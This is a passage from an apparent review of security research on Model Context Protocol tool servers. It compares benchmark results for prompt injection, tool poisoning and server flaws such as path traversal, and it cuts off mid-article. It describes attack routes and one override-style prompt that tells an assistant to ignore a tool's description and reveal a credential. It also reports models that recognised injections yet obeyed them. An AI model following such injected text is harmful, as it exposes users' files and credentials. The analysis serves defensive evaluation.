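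The test setup also made some frameworks look more alike than they are. LangChain, Google ADK, DSPy, smolagents and LlamaIndex can fail or drop one of the tools when two servers use the same tool name. To keep the tests running, Shaikh and Montaruli merged the tool lists themselves and kept the attacker's version. In those 14 scenarios, the attacker's text reached the model because of this merge, not because of how the framework behaved. A real user might have seen an error or been left with the legitimate tool.

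The similar averages could also hide interactions, as in the invented example. Shaikh and Montaruli compared the nine frameworks with a chi-squared test, which checks whether differences between groups are larger than expected by chance, and found no sign of a difference (*p* = 0.91). But the test pools all the models, so it cannot detect a framework that makes one model safer and another more vulnerable.

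An individual model's rate can differ between frameworks. The gap between the best and worst of the nine frameworks was 10.2 percentage points for the median model, zero for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, and 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

For a typical model, the framework may matter very little. Each combination of model and framework has only 45 scenarios, so the median gap of 10.2 points is a difference of four or five scenarios. In the repeat run, 6.5% of verdicts changed, or about three per combination. If those changes are random, nine identical frameworks would show a gap of roughly 8 points between the highest and lowest rate. Llama 4 Maverick's gap of about 16 scenarios is too large to explain this way. A company that uses it should test it in its own framework, because the model's overall rate of 44.1% could be far from the rate there.

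Frameworks could also do more to stop attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that checks a tool's description for instructions, encoded text and unusual length when the server connects. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios, but also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they referred to another tool by name. The search for instructions accounted for all 20 detections. The scanner missed attacks in other languages, attacks phrased as policy and attacks outside the description. An attacker who knew its rules could presumably reword many of the 20 to avoid detection.

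These results do not show how a server's design affects attacks, because every combination was tested with the same hostile server and the same honest one, both running locally. The scenarios varied the text that the hostile server sent, but not how either server was built. An honest server that limited where its web tools could send data might have prevented many of the thefts with every model, but the study could not have detected this.

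### Seven finished products

Other researchers test applications as users install them. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested four poisoned tools on seven products in November 2025. They call these products "clients", but the MCP term is "hosts". The tools were designed to make the assistant read private files, log the user's activity, show a link with a hidden destination, or download and run a script. "Partial" means the attack worked with warnings or limits.

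| Product | Model | Private files | Logging | Hidden link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
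| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Cursor | Several, not named | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Huang and colleagues tried four attacks on each product and report success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. The 0% excludes a partial success. If partial successes were excluded for every product, Continue, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Langflow would also score 0%, and Cline would score 25%. Huang and colleagues still name Cline as one of the two most secure products, although it ran the attacker's script.

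They also conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because the same model produced different outcomes in different products. But their data suggest the opposite, since the only three products that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone each had three safe results and one partial one. Cursor, the only product whose model is unknown, failed every test. It may have weak protections, a more compliant model, or both.

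Huang and colleagues attribute many of the safe results to the model. Claude Desktop, Continue and Cline refused to read the private files when they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cline's protection is harder to attribute to either the model or the framework. Huang and colleagues credit Cline with detecting patterns typical of injections, but the evidence they describe is a first-person warning that the model could have written.

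The hidden link is the clearest case of a product affecting the result. Claude Desktop refused to create the link. Continue created it but showed the real address when the user hovered over it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI run in a text terminal, which, according to Huang and colleagues, cannot display such a link whatever the model does.

The script test may not have measured injection. Cursor and Cline ran the script when "explicitly instructed" to, and if that instruction came from the user, the model was doing what its user had asked.

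### Three platforms and 17 attacks

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared three platforms, each with a different model. It ran each attack 15 times and grouped the attacks by the part of the system they target.

| Target of the attack | Claude Desktop (Claude Opus 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-4.1) | Cursor (automatic model choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 33.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Protocol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
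| Server | 78.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Host | 58.3% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The two protocol attacks always succeeded, but a more cautious model would have made no difference to either. In one, the attacker intercepts unencrypted traffic between client and server. In the other, a malicious website that the user visits gains access to a tool server on the user's computer. Some attacks in the other groups also don't depend on the model's behavior, such as a faulty configuration file that stops the host from working.

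Success rates varied much more for the attacks that do involve the model. A user prompt that told the assistant to ignore a tool's description and reveal a credential never worked on Claude Desktop, worked 26.7% of the time on OpenAI's platform and always worked on Cursor. The three setups differ in both model and product, so either or both could explain the difference.

Two of the low attack success rates are unrelated to recognising an attack. One is from the tool-shadowing test, in which a hostile tool changes the output of a legitimate tool that has just run. The attack succeeded on Cursor only 6.7% of the time, the lowest rate of the three. Yang and colleagues investigated and found that Cursor limits how many tools can run in sequence in a single turn. Their table nevertheless lists the other 93.3% as refusals.

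Indirect prompt injection through a text file had a success rate of 0% on OpenAI's platform. The assistant tried to carry out the hidden command, but every attempt failed because of a file path error. If the path had been correct, the rate might have been close to 100%.

### Why a product comparison cannot isolate the model

A product combines a model with a system prompt, built-in tools, permission dialogs, filters and a way of displaying results. When a tester switches from Claude Desktop to Cursor, all of these can change at once. Comparing the two products still helps someone choose between them, but it does not show what would happen if Cursor's users selected another model or Anthropic put a new model into Claude Desktop.

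A tester could separate the model's part from the framework's by running several models in each product, but vendors limit which models are available. A different team, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), tested five models on Cursor and Claude Desktop in *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*. Claude Desktop offered only Anthropic's Sonnet models at the time, so only two of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, could run in both products. That leaves a two-by-two comparison like the one in the invented example.

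This team also varied what mcpvenom held constant. They built 114 malicious servers that carried the attack in different places, such as a tool's description, its code, its result or the server's configuration. Success rates depended on the host, the model and where the attack was placed. Servers that spread the attack over several components often had higher success rates than those that used only one. As in COPEX, some of the servers contain malicious code of their own, so the overall rates measure more than the model's resistance.

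### The stage at which an injection stops

Swapping components can show which ones affect the outcome, but not the stage at which an attack failed. In mcpvenom, the verdict is the same whether Pydantic AI rejects a tool at the start or AG2 fails to complete a call at the end. A log of each stage would show which of these happened.

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) kept such a log. They put a unique code into each attack text and tracked it through a system with two agents. The first agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction and writes a summary to shared memory. The second reads the summary and sends a report. The log records whether the code appears in the text the first agent receives, in the summary, in the text the second agent reads, and in an outgoing message.

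All five models ran in the same software, so the differences between them come from the models. When both agents used GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek Chat v3, the code always reached the outgoing message. With GPT-5-mini, it got into the summary in 3 of 20 runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it never did in 40 runs. The log shows at which step the code disappeared, but not why. A good summary would leave out a stray instruction even if the model had not recognised an attack.

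How the injected instruction reached the model mattered as much as which model it was. DeepSeek followed the instruction in all 8 runs where it came in a tool result, and in none of the 24 where it was already stored in memory. Wang and Zhang suggest that DeepSeek gives more weight to live tool results than to stored notes, though they could not look inside the model to check.

In a later test with PDF files, the log showed that GPT-5-mini did not call the tool that opens the PDF in any of its 18 runs, so the code never reached the model. Without the log, its 0% attack success rate would have looked like perfect resistance.

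How well defences in the surrounding software worked also depended on the attack's route. Wang and Zhang tried a keyword filter on the shared memory against 12 PDF attacks, and it stopped all of them. It could not block instructions that were already in the memory when the agents started, and it failed to stop attacks that arrived through a web page on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek.

Wang and Zhang also gave the two agents different models, with three runs for each pair. Claude Haiku kept the code out of the memory when it wrote the summary, but when it read a summary by GPT-4o-mini, it carried out the instruction in two of three runs. Wang and Zhang conclude that Claude's protection may work when it writes to memory but not when it reads from it. Three runs are very weak evidence for this, and it conflicts with their earlier tests, in which both Claude models read poisoned records from memory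 and never obeyed them.

GPT-4o-mini obeyed the hidden instruction in all three runs when DeepSeek had written the summary, but in none when GPT-4o-mini had written it itself. Wang and Zhang think DeepSeek may copy the instruction word for word, whereas GPT-4o-mini weakens it by paraphrasing. If they are right, GPT-4o-mini's resistance in such a system depends partly on which model writes its input, so testers would need to vary that model too.

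## Flaws in the server itself, and who is asked to fix what

Some flaws are in the server's own code, so they remain whichever model and framework a company chooses. The calendar server, for example, pastes an unchecked date into a command.

Three kinds of flaw come up again and again:

- *Unsanitised arguments.* The server hands a value from the call to a command line, a database or another program without checking it. In a variant called server-side request forgery, the value is a web address, and the server can be made to contact machines on its owner's private network.
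- *Access outside the permitted path.* The owner restricts the server to one folder, but the server accepts a path that leads elsewhere. This is also known as path traversal.
- *Missing authentication.* The server carries out calls from anyone who can reach it over the network.

### How common these flaws are

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws, for entries from January 2025 to February 2026. The search found 119 records, but most concerned other things abbreviated "MCP", such as parts of the Linux kernel. Removing these, along with duplicates and incomplete entries, left 24 flaws. Eleven were in servers, eight in clients and five in software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build both.

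In 18 of the 24 cases, the software failed to check its input properly. All five path traversal flaws were in servers. Eight of the 13 client and SDK flaws that He et al. list let an attacker run commands or code, so the list doesn't support their claim that such flaws tend to involve matters such as access rights and stored passwords.

They rate 21 of the 24 flaws as critical or high in severity, which may be too many. For example, they rate all three flaws in Anthropic's Git server as critical, but The Hacker News (2026) gives two of them scores of 8.1 and 7.1 on a 10-point scale where "critical" starts at 9. A newer version of the scale puts both at about 6.4, which is medium.

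A list of reported flaws also can't show what share of servers have one. Padilla (2026) comes closer in *Exposed by Design* by testing live servers on the internet. In July 2026, he confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them with a program that sends unusual but harmless requests and looks for responses that suggest a flaw. He then checked the strongest findings by hand and reported 68 flaws to the servers' maintainers. One server put a search term into a database query without checking it. Another would fetch any web address, including an internal one from which cloud servers can obtain login credentials.

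Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant access to an online service. Some of these used a fixed password or key instead, so fewer than 91.8% were open to everyone. The sample was also skewed, because Padilla excluded servers that answered his first request with an authentication error. In the one scan where he counted servers that let anyone use their tools, he found 106 out of 464, or 23%. An earlier survey that Shaikh and Montaruli cite found that 40.55% of 7,973 remote servers had no authentication.

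Some of the open servers are very dangerous. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that offer to run operating system commands without requiring credentials. He identified them mainly from their names and descriptions, so some may do less than those suggest. His results also cover only servers on the internet, and he worked alone, so nobody else has checked his verdicts.

Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, examined source code instead. Their program scanned 39,884 public repositories for places where a tool's argument can reach a dangerous function unchecked. A language model then wrote requests meant to trigger each suspected flaw, and an agent carried them out on a running copy of the server. The program counted a flaw only if it detected a real effect. It confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which have received CVE numbers so far.

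That is about one flaw per 376 repositories, compared with one per six servers in Padilla's audit. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Sun and colleagues looked for only three types of flaw, all involving unchecked arguments, and could test only servers that run without outside services. Their figure is therefore a lower bound.

They also tested 130 servers with known flaws using a scanner from the network company Cisco, which judges servers mainly by their tool descriptions. It missed 73.1% of them, because badly written code can have a harmless description. VIPER-MCP missed only 7.7%, but it had discovered 67 of the 130 flawed servers itself. If it found all 67 again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or 16%.

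### How much a more resistant model helps

If a server is exposed to the internet and lacks authentication, the choice of model makes no difference, because an attacker can call the server directly. A server on the user's own computer normally receives calls only from the host, so an outsider usually has to go through the model, which may refuse.

Sun and colleagues tested five models as the agent. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attacks, they triggered flaws in 83 of the 130 servers with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent and 88 with Qwen3-235B, and the other three models fell in between. Which model wrote the attacks mattered far more. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused to write them, and its attacks never worked on more than two servers.

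This is weak evidence about indirect prompt injection, because the attacks came as the user's own request and the agent had no outside instruction to recognise. Also, none of the five models was among the most resistant in mcpvenom.

A model can also block an attack without detecting it. In two cases that Sun and colleagues describe, the agent kept replacing a malformed argument with a normal one. The attacks succeeded after five and eight rounds of rewording, so this habit slows a persistent attacker but does not replace a check in the server.

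### Anthropic's Git server

Git is a program that records the history of a software project in a folder called a repository. Anthropic's `mcp-server-git` lets a model use Git, and it is also a reference implementation, an official example for other developers. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws that this security firm discovered in 2025:

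- CVE-2025-68145: the owner could restrict the server to one repository, but the server never compared the path in a call with that restriction.
- CVE-2025-68143: the tool that creates a repository accepted any folder on the computer. Once a folder was a repository, the server's other tools could read its files.
- CVE-2025-68144: two tools passed an argument straight to the Git program, which could mistake it for a command-line option and overwrite a file.

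An attack on any of them follows the same steps:

1. The attacker plants text where the model will read it, such as in a project's readme file, a bug report or a web page.
2. The model follows the text and writes a call with a path or argument that the server should not accept.
3. The host delivers the call to the server.
4. The server fails to check the argument and acts on it.
5. Git reads or changes files with the user's permissions.

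A more resistant model stops the attack at step 2. Cyata doesn't report how often any model obeyed the planted text, so we can't tell from its account how much protection a particular model would give.

Only a patch fixes step 4. The server now rejects arguments that look like options and checks that the value refers to something in the repository's history, according to *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. He et al. report that the server also checks paths against the owner's restriction. Without the patch, an attacker who controls the client could still exploit the flaws without having to persuade a model.

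The damage also depends on what else the user has connected. With the Git server alone, an attacker could delete files or load private ones into the model's context, but couldn't send them anywhere. To run their own code, they also needed a tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's file-system server or the one built into many code editors. Disconnecting that tool would have limited the damage without fixing the flaws in the Git server.

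Anthropic took almost six months to fix these flaws. Cyata reported the missing path checks on 24 June 2025, and a day later the report was marked as informative, meaning no action was required. On 6 July, Cyata sent a second report showing more serious consequences. Anthropic reopened the case that month, accepted it in September and committed a fix on 17 December. INCIBE lists version 2025.12.17 as the fixed one, while Cyata and The Hacker News list 2025.12.18, so the safer choice is the later version or a newer one.

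### Five rejected reports

Anthropic eventually accepted responsibility for fixing the Git server's flaws. Vendors have been less willing to accept responsibility for behaviour they intended. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations before publishing their study, and the organisations rejected all five.

| Recipient | Problem reported | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the MCP SDK | A server can redefine a tool after the user has approved it | The host should review tool calls; a notification would not help, because the attacker controls it |
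| LangChain | The library does not verify what a server sends | The library is supposed to pass the information on exactly as it receives it |
| LangChain | The library skips a check of a call's arguments against the tool's schema | It works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | A server can change a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted |
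| deepset, for Haystack | Poisoned descriptions reach the model | Users should vet a server like any other outside service |

AutoGen is a separate project from AG2, the framework that did very well in mcpvenom. Of the four organisations, deepset came closest to a concession, promising to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli's conclusion that no layer takes responsibility for tool poisoning is slightly too strong, because the SDK's maintainers assign that responsibility to the host, and Microsoft and deepset assign it to whoever chooses the server. Only LangChain names nobody in its answers, although Shaikh and Montaruli read them as pointing to the companies that make the models. But those companies don't guarantee resistance to injection in their contracts, and a user who has approved a server may never learn that its tools have changed.

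### The command that starts a local server

A similar dispute concerns servers that run on the user's own computer. The host starts such a server by running a command from its settings, then exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output, a method called STDIO. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw in the design of MCP. The firm claimed that the flaw affected up to 200,000 servers and software with more than 150 million downloads.

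ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* recounts how the researchers found it. GPT Researcher, a research assistant, let users enter the command for starting a tool server. It ran any command the researchers entered, even if no tool server started. They traced the behaviour through LangChain's code to Anthropic's SDK. They say they ran commands this way on six companies' live services, and that their reports led to ten CVE entries.

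Anthropic told OX Security that the behaviour was expected and not a valid vulnerability, because the user must explicitly approve the change to the settings file. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO and stressed that developers are responsible for securing their own code. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic declined to change the protocol, although it had donated MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025.

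Anthropic's answer makes sense for a desktop application. The setting exists to start a program, and somebody who can edit the owner's settings can probably run programs anyway. The answer is weaker for a web service like GPT Researcher, where the person who enters the command may be a stranger to the machine's owner. OX Security's figure of 200,000 servers does not separate the two situations, so it does not estimate how many servers a stranger could take over.

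flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four changes that OX Security proposed. Servers would start only from a declared manifest instead of a free-form command, the SDK would block high-risk programs by default, developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before they could use variable arguments, and marketplaces would require signed security information.

### Should libraries check, or should users?

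The best argument for the vendors is that a library can't distinguish hostile instructions from useful ones. Legitimate tool descriptions also contain instructions, such as advice to use another tool for a certain task, and this kind of advice caused most of the false alarms in Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner. A library that removed such sentences would break legitimate servers, and developers might rely too heavily on an imperfect filter. The host can judge better because it has the user's request and can ask the user again.

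On the other hand, users can't realistically vet every server. Few can read the code, and a server can change its descriptions after approval. Even a careful user who trusted the official example Git server would have installed three flaws. "Developers are not security engineers", as the OX Security researchers put it, and a fix in a shared library protects everyone who builds on it. He et al. describe such a fix in the TypeScript MCP SDK, which originally left a protection against hostile websites switched off. Version 1.24.0 switched it on, and other projects gained the protection when they updated.

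These arguments conflict only when a check has to interpret text. A library can store a fingerprint of each tool description and warn the host when it changes, without interpreting or altering the text. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that does this. Authentication doesn't require interpreting text either. Padilla points out that MCP's designers originally had local servers in mind, which the operating system shields from outsiders, and that authentication remained optional when remote servers were introduced. He recommends that SDKs require it unless the developer turns it off. Both measures would leave the data unchanged, so the vendors' best argument doesn't apply to them.

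### A rule for classifying a finding

Four questions help to decide where a finding belongs. If the answer to more than one is yes, the finding is a combination.

1. Did the model make a call that the user had not asked for because it followed somebody else's text? If so, the finding belongs to the model.
2. Did the host or its framework mishandle a call or a setting, for example by delivering the call to the wrong tool, hiding its arguments from the user or letting an outsider change the settings? If so, it belongs to the framework or host.
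3. Should the server have refused the same call from a short script? If so, it belongs to the server.
4. Would the flaw exist in software that follows the specification exactly, and could a new rule in the specification remove it without relying on the model's judgement? If so, it belongs to the protocol.

A coding error in an SDK counts as a flaw in the server or host built with it. A tool meant to run commands is not flawed just because it runs them, and Sun and colleagues treat such tools the same way.

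| Case | Model | Framework or host | Server | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile readme file leads to a bad call to the Git server | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A server redefines an approved tool, and the model follows the new description | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A stranger enters the command that starts a local server | No | Yes | No | No |

The Git case involves both the model and the server. The host delivered the call correctly, and the protocol's draft specification already requires servers to validate their inputs.

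In the redefined-tool case, the hostile server is the attacker, so the question is whether the honest server, whose tools the model misuses, has a flaw. That server receives a valid call. The specification does not require a host to request approval again when a tool's description changes. Such a rule would stop the silent swap whatever the model does. The SDK's maintainers would assign this case to the host instead, and hosts could add the check without a new rule.

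The stranger's command runs before any model is involved, and there may not be a tool server at all. A host can follow the specification and avoid the flaw by letting only the computer's owner use this setting, so the fault lies with the application that opened it to strangers. OX Security would blame the protocol, because so many developers have made the same mistake. Still, safer defaults in the SDK might well be the quickest way to protect the applications' users.

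## Whether capability, reasoning or training predicts resistance

When the weakness is in the model, a company can choose a different one, so it would help to know in advance which models resist attacks. Buyers can easily look up a model's test scores, its size and whether it reasons before it acts, but none of these reliably predicts resistance. Training probably matters more, but outsiders can see very little of it.

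### Are better models easier to hijack?

MCPTox and MCP Security Bench both conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. They argue that these models are better at following instructions, including injected ones. Both papers call this *inverse scaling*, a term for results that get worse as models become larger or more capable.

As evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable, Wang and colleagues cite the high attack success rates of models they describe as powerful, such as o1-mini (72.8%) and Phi-4 (70.2%). They also note that in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the model with 32 billion parameters had a higher rate than the one with 8 billion. But the rates in that family don't rise consistently with size. With reasoning off, they were 14.0% at 8 billion parameters, 5.1% at 14 billion, 23.7% at 32 billion and 17.2% at 235 billion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time,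 had less than half of o1-mini's rate.

The figures from Zhang and colleagues fit the claim better. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks under attack (86.4%) and also had the highest attack success rate (60.9%). Across their ten models, the correlation between the two measures is about 0.81. GPT-5 is the main exception. It completed almost as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1 but had a far lower attack success rate. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.94.

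However, a model that uses tools badly will also fail to carry out the attacker's instructions. Suppose two models each attempt half of the injected instructions they read, but the first makes the necessary tool calls correctly 90% of the time and the second only 40%. Attacks then succeed 45% of the time against the first model and 20% against the second. The second looks more than twice as safe, even though it is just as likely to attempt what the attacker asks.

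Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size, but the newer Llama 3.3 completed 61.0% of tasks in MCP Security Bench, compared with 37.5% for Llama 3.1. Attacks also succeeded about twice as often against Llama 3.3 (46.6% vs. 23.4%). This may be because it follows attackers' instructions more readily, or simply because it is better at using tools.

DeepSeek-R1 seems to be a more extreme case. Attacks succeeded against it 70.9% of the time in MCPTox, which counts the calls a model writes, but only 3.6% of the time in mcpvenom, where the framework also had to send the call. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of the model's vulnerability. The attack texts also differed, so the gap doesn't reflect only R1's skill with tools.

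This confound weakens the explanation more than the warning, because more attacks will succeed if a company replaces a less capable model with a more capable one that tries to follow malicious instructions just as often.

### Science scores and model size

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate in the Arena with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to be slightly more resistant, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.31) and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3), so it could easily have arisen by chance.

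With only 13 models, the result is uncertain, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.74 to +0.29. This is evidence against a strong tendency for models with better science scores to be more vulnerable, but they could still be considerably more resistant.

Models with similar benchmark scores also had different attack success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Gemini did worst in the computer-use scenarios, which Kimi could not run, and this explains part of the gap.

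The Arena and MCP Security Bench don't necessarily contradict each other, because the Arena compares vulnerability with knowledge of science, while MCP Security Bench compares it with success at using tools. Skill with tools probably also mattered less in the Arena, where the model had only one turn to act.

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between size and security among the 34 models they tested in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. They used "threat snapshots", which each reproduce a single moment in an agent's work and add an attack. The model responds once, so it doesn't have to work through a long task before it encounters the attack. They selected the attacks from 194,331 that members of the public had written in a game. The benchmark combines attacks typed by a user with attacks hidden in documents or tool definitions, so the result is only partly about tool servers.

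### Newer and larger models from the same developer

Comparing models from one developer removes some differences between companies. In the Arena, resistance among Claude models rose with capability, from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable and more resistant than Nova 1 Premier.

In mcpvenom, the three newer Claude models had rates below 2%, compared with 12.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Mistral's larger and newer models had higher rates. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that how much a provider invests in alignment (training a model to behave as intended) predicts resistance better than the model's size or release date.

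Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment company, informally tested 42 models and described the results in a forum post. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, the largest model was the most resistant, but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, each failed 80 of 90 trials. Fisher ran only six trials of each kind per model, so small differences in his data mean little.

| Comparison | Attack success rate | Possible explanation |
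|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5 (mcpvenom) | 14.5% to 1.9% | Better training against injection |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro (Arena replay) | 45% to 16% | Better training against injection |
| Nemotron 3, 30B to flagship (Fisher) | 94% to 34% | More safety training for the flagship, or an effect of size |
| Mistral Large 2 to Large 3 (mcpvenom) | 21.6% to 43.7% | Better tool use, or weaker training against injection |
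| Ministral 3 14B to Mistral Large 3 (mcpvenom) | 34.3% to 43.7% | Better tool use, or weaker training against injection |

Falls in attack success rates are more informative than rises. Claude Sonnet 5 is unlikely to be worse with tools than its predecessor, so its lower rate probably isn't due to failures in using them. Mistral Large 3 may well be better with tools than Mistral Large 2, so its higher rate is harder to interpret: it could reflect better tool use rather than weaker resistance.

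Fisher's results are some evidence that skill with tools doesn't fully explain Mistral's vulnerability. Most of his attacks only asked the model to print a certain phrase, which requires no tools, and Mistral Large 3 still failed 80 of 90 trials. A Gemma 3 model with only 4 billion parameters resisted all 90 while answering the users' questions correctly.

The Gemini comparison is biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro because 344 of the 2,679 replayed attacks had originally succeeded against that model, but the bias is too small to explain the gap. Even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the remaining attacks would have succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with at most 18% against Gemini 3 Pro.

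### Does reasoning help?

Some models let the user switch reasoning on or off, which allows a cleaner test of its effect because the model stays the same. The table compares results from MCPTox, the Arena's replay and a newer study, *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | MCPTox | 14.0% | 41.8% |
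| Qwen3 14B | MCPTox | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | MCPTox | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | MCPTox | 17.2% | 50.6% |
| Kimi K2 | Arena replay | 35% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | Jia and colleagues, four areas of work | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3 14B | Jia and colleagues, banking | 94% | 69% |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | Jia and colleagues, banking | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jia and colleagues, banking and Slack | 62% | 80% |

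Reasoning made every Qwen3 model more vulnerable in MCPTox, by 22 to 35 percentage points. In the Arena's replay, the reasoning version of Kimi K2 was slightly more resistant than the version without reasoning, but Dziemian and colleagues list the two as separate models, so they may differ in other ways.

Jia and colleagues ran the most controlled test. They replayed tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark exactly up to the point where the agent reads the attacker's text in a tool result, then let the agent continue several times from there, with reasoning on and off. To check whether sampling settings, which control randomness, could explain the difference, they also ran Qwen3 8B with reasoning off but with the settings it normally uses for reasoning. In the banking tasks, this changed its rate only from 60% to 59%, whereas turning reasoning on lowered it to 38%.

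The same two Qwen3 models were more vulnerable with reasoning in MCPTox but less vulnerable with it in AgentDojo. The difference may come from where the attack is placed. MCPTox puts a rule in a tool's description, and reasoning could make it easier for the model to connect that rule with a later request. AgentDojo puts the attack in a tool result, written as an urgent message from the user, and reasoning may give the model a chance to check whether the message is genuine. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

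Other studies also disagree about whether reasoning helps. Bazinska and colleagues report that better reasoning generally improves security, but *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that reasoning made Qwen-Flash more vulnerable in nearly every setting.

Jia and colleagues also measured when the agent decides whether to obey. For each starting point *s*, they estimated *p*(*s*), the probability that a run from that point obeys the attacker. They then calculated how much of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between starting points:

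*V* = Var[*p*(*s*)] ÷ *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

Here *ȳ* is the overall share of runs that obey. *V* is 1 if each starting point always leads to the same result, which means the outcome is settled as soon as the agent reads the attack, and 0 if the attacker has the same chance of success from every starting point. For Qwen3 8B, *V* fell from 0.91 without reasoning to 0.62 with it, so a good part of the decision happens during the reasoning.

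The agent decides gradually whether to follow the attack. In the banking tasks, 66% of the variation was settled when the agent read the attack, 78% after the first 30% of its reasoning and 87% after 70%. Reasoning also changed which situations were dangerous, so a company that switches it on can't assume that the agent still has the same weak points.

A model can notice an attack and still obey it. In the banking situations where the outcome varied, the injected text came up early in the reasoning in most of the runs where the attack succeeded and in nearly half of those where it failed. Fisher found that Qwen3.5 identified the injection in 62 of 86 trials and obeyed it in 39 of those 62. It sometimes guessed in its reasoning that it was being tested and that the tester wanted it to comply, so its failures may partly reflect how artificial the test looked. MiniMax M3 noticed the injection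 in 81 of 87 trials and complied in only five.

### Training against injection

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training determine its resistance more than its general capability does. Like Shaikh and Montaruli, they infer this from differences between models rather than by testing the effect of training directly. Models from different companies also differ in how they split text into tokens and handle long contexts, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that this may contribute to the differences in resistance.

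Researchers have published several training methods, and Dziemian and colleagues cite four:

- *The instruction hierarchy* trains a model to give priority to instructions from privileged sources.
- *Deliberative alignment* uses a model's reasoning to make it safer.
- *StruQ* uses structured queries to defend against injection.
- *SecAlign* uses preference optimisation, a technique that trains a model to favour one kind of response over another.

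The Arena tested one of these methods under heavy attack. Meta entered SecAlign 70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, and advised the organisers on how to run it, so a faulty setup is unlikely. The replay collection still contains 217 successful attacks on SecAlign, with at most nine per scenario, so participants must have broken it in at least 25 scenarios. Because SecAlign cannot process images, it could run no more than 33 scenarios.

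Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, which also could not process images, contributed 211 and 253 attacks. By this crude count, SecAlign was broken about as widely as they were. Its training may still have helped, since the same model without that training, which the Arena did not include, might have done even worse.

How models resist is some of the best evidence that training matters. In MCPTox, every model explicitly refused in less than 3% of its valid outputs, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 42% of its cells in mcpvenom. A difference this large is what one would expect if Anthropic had trained its newer models to spot injected instructions, although the attacks were different and a more capable model may recognise more of them without special training.

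A developer could test the explanation properly by training two copies of the same model, only one of them to resist injection, and having people attack both with new texts. The developer would also have to check that both copies can still use tools. Providers don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to make this comparison with the leading commercial models.

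## When two attack success rates can be compared

DeepSeek-R1 had an attack success rate of 70.9% in MCPTox, the second highest of 20 model configurations, but only 3.6% in mcpvenom, the fourth lowest of 18 models. A company that read only one of these studies could reject the model or shortlist it, depending on which one it read.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examines when attack success rates can be compared. The paper is about jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model comply with their own harmful requests, but most of its argument applies equally to tool servers.

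### Two conditions for a comparison

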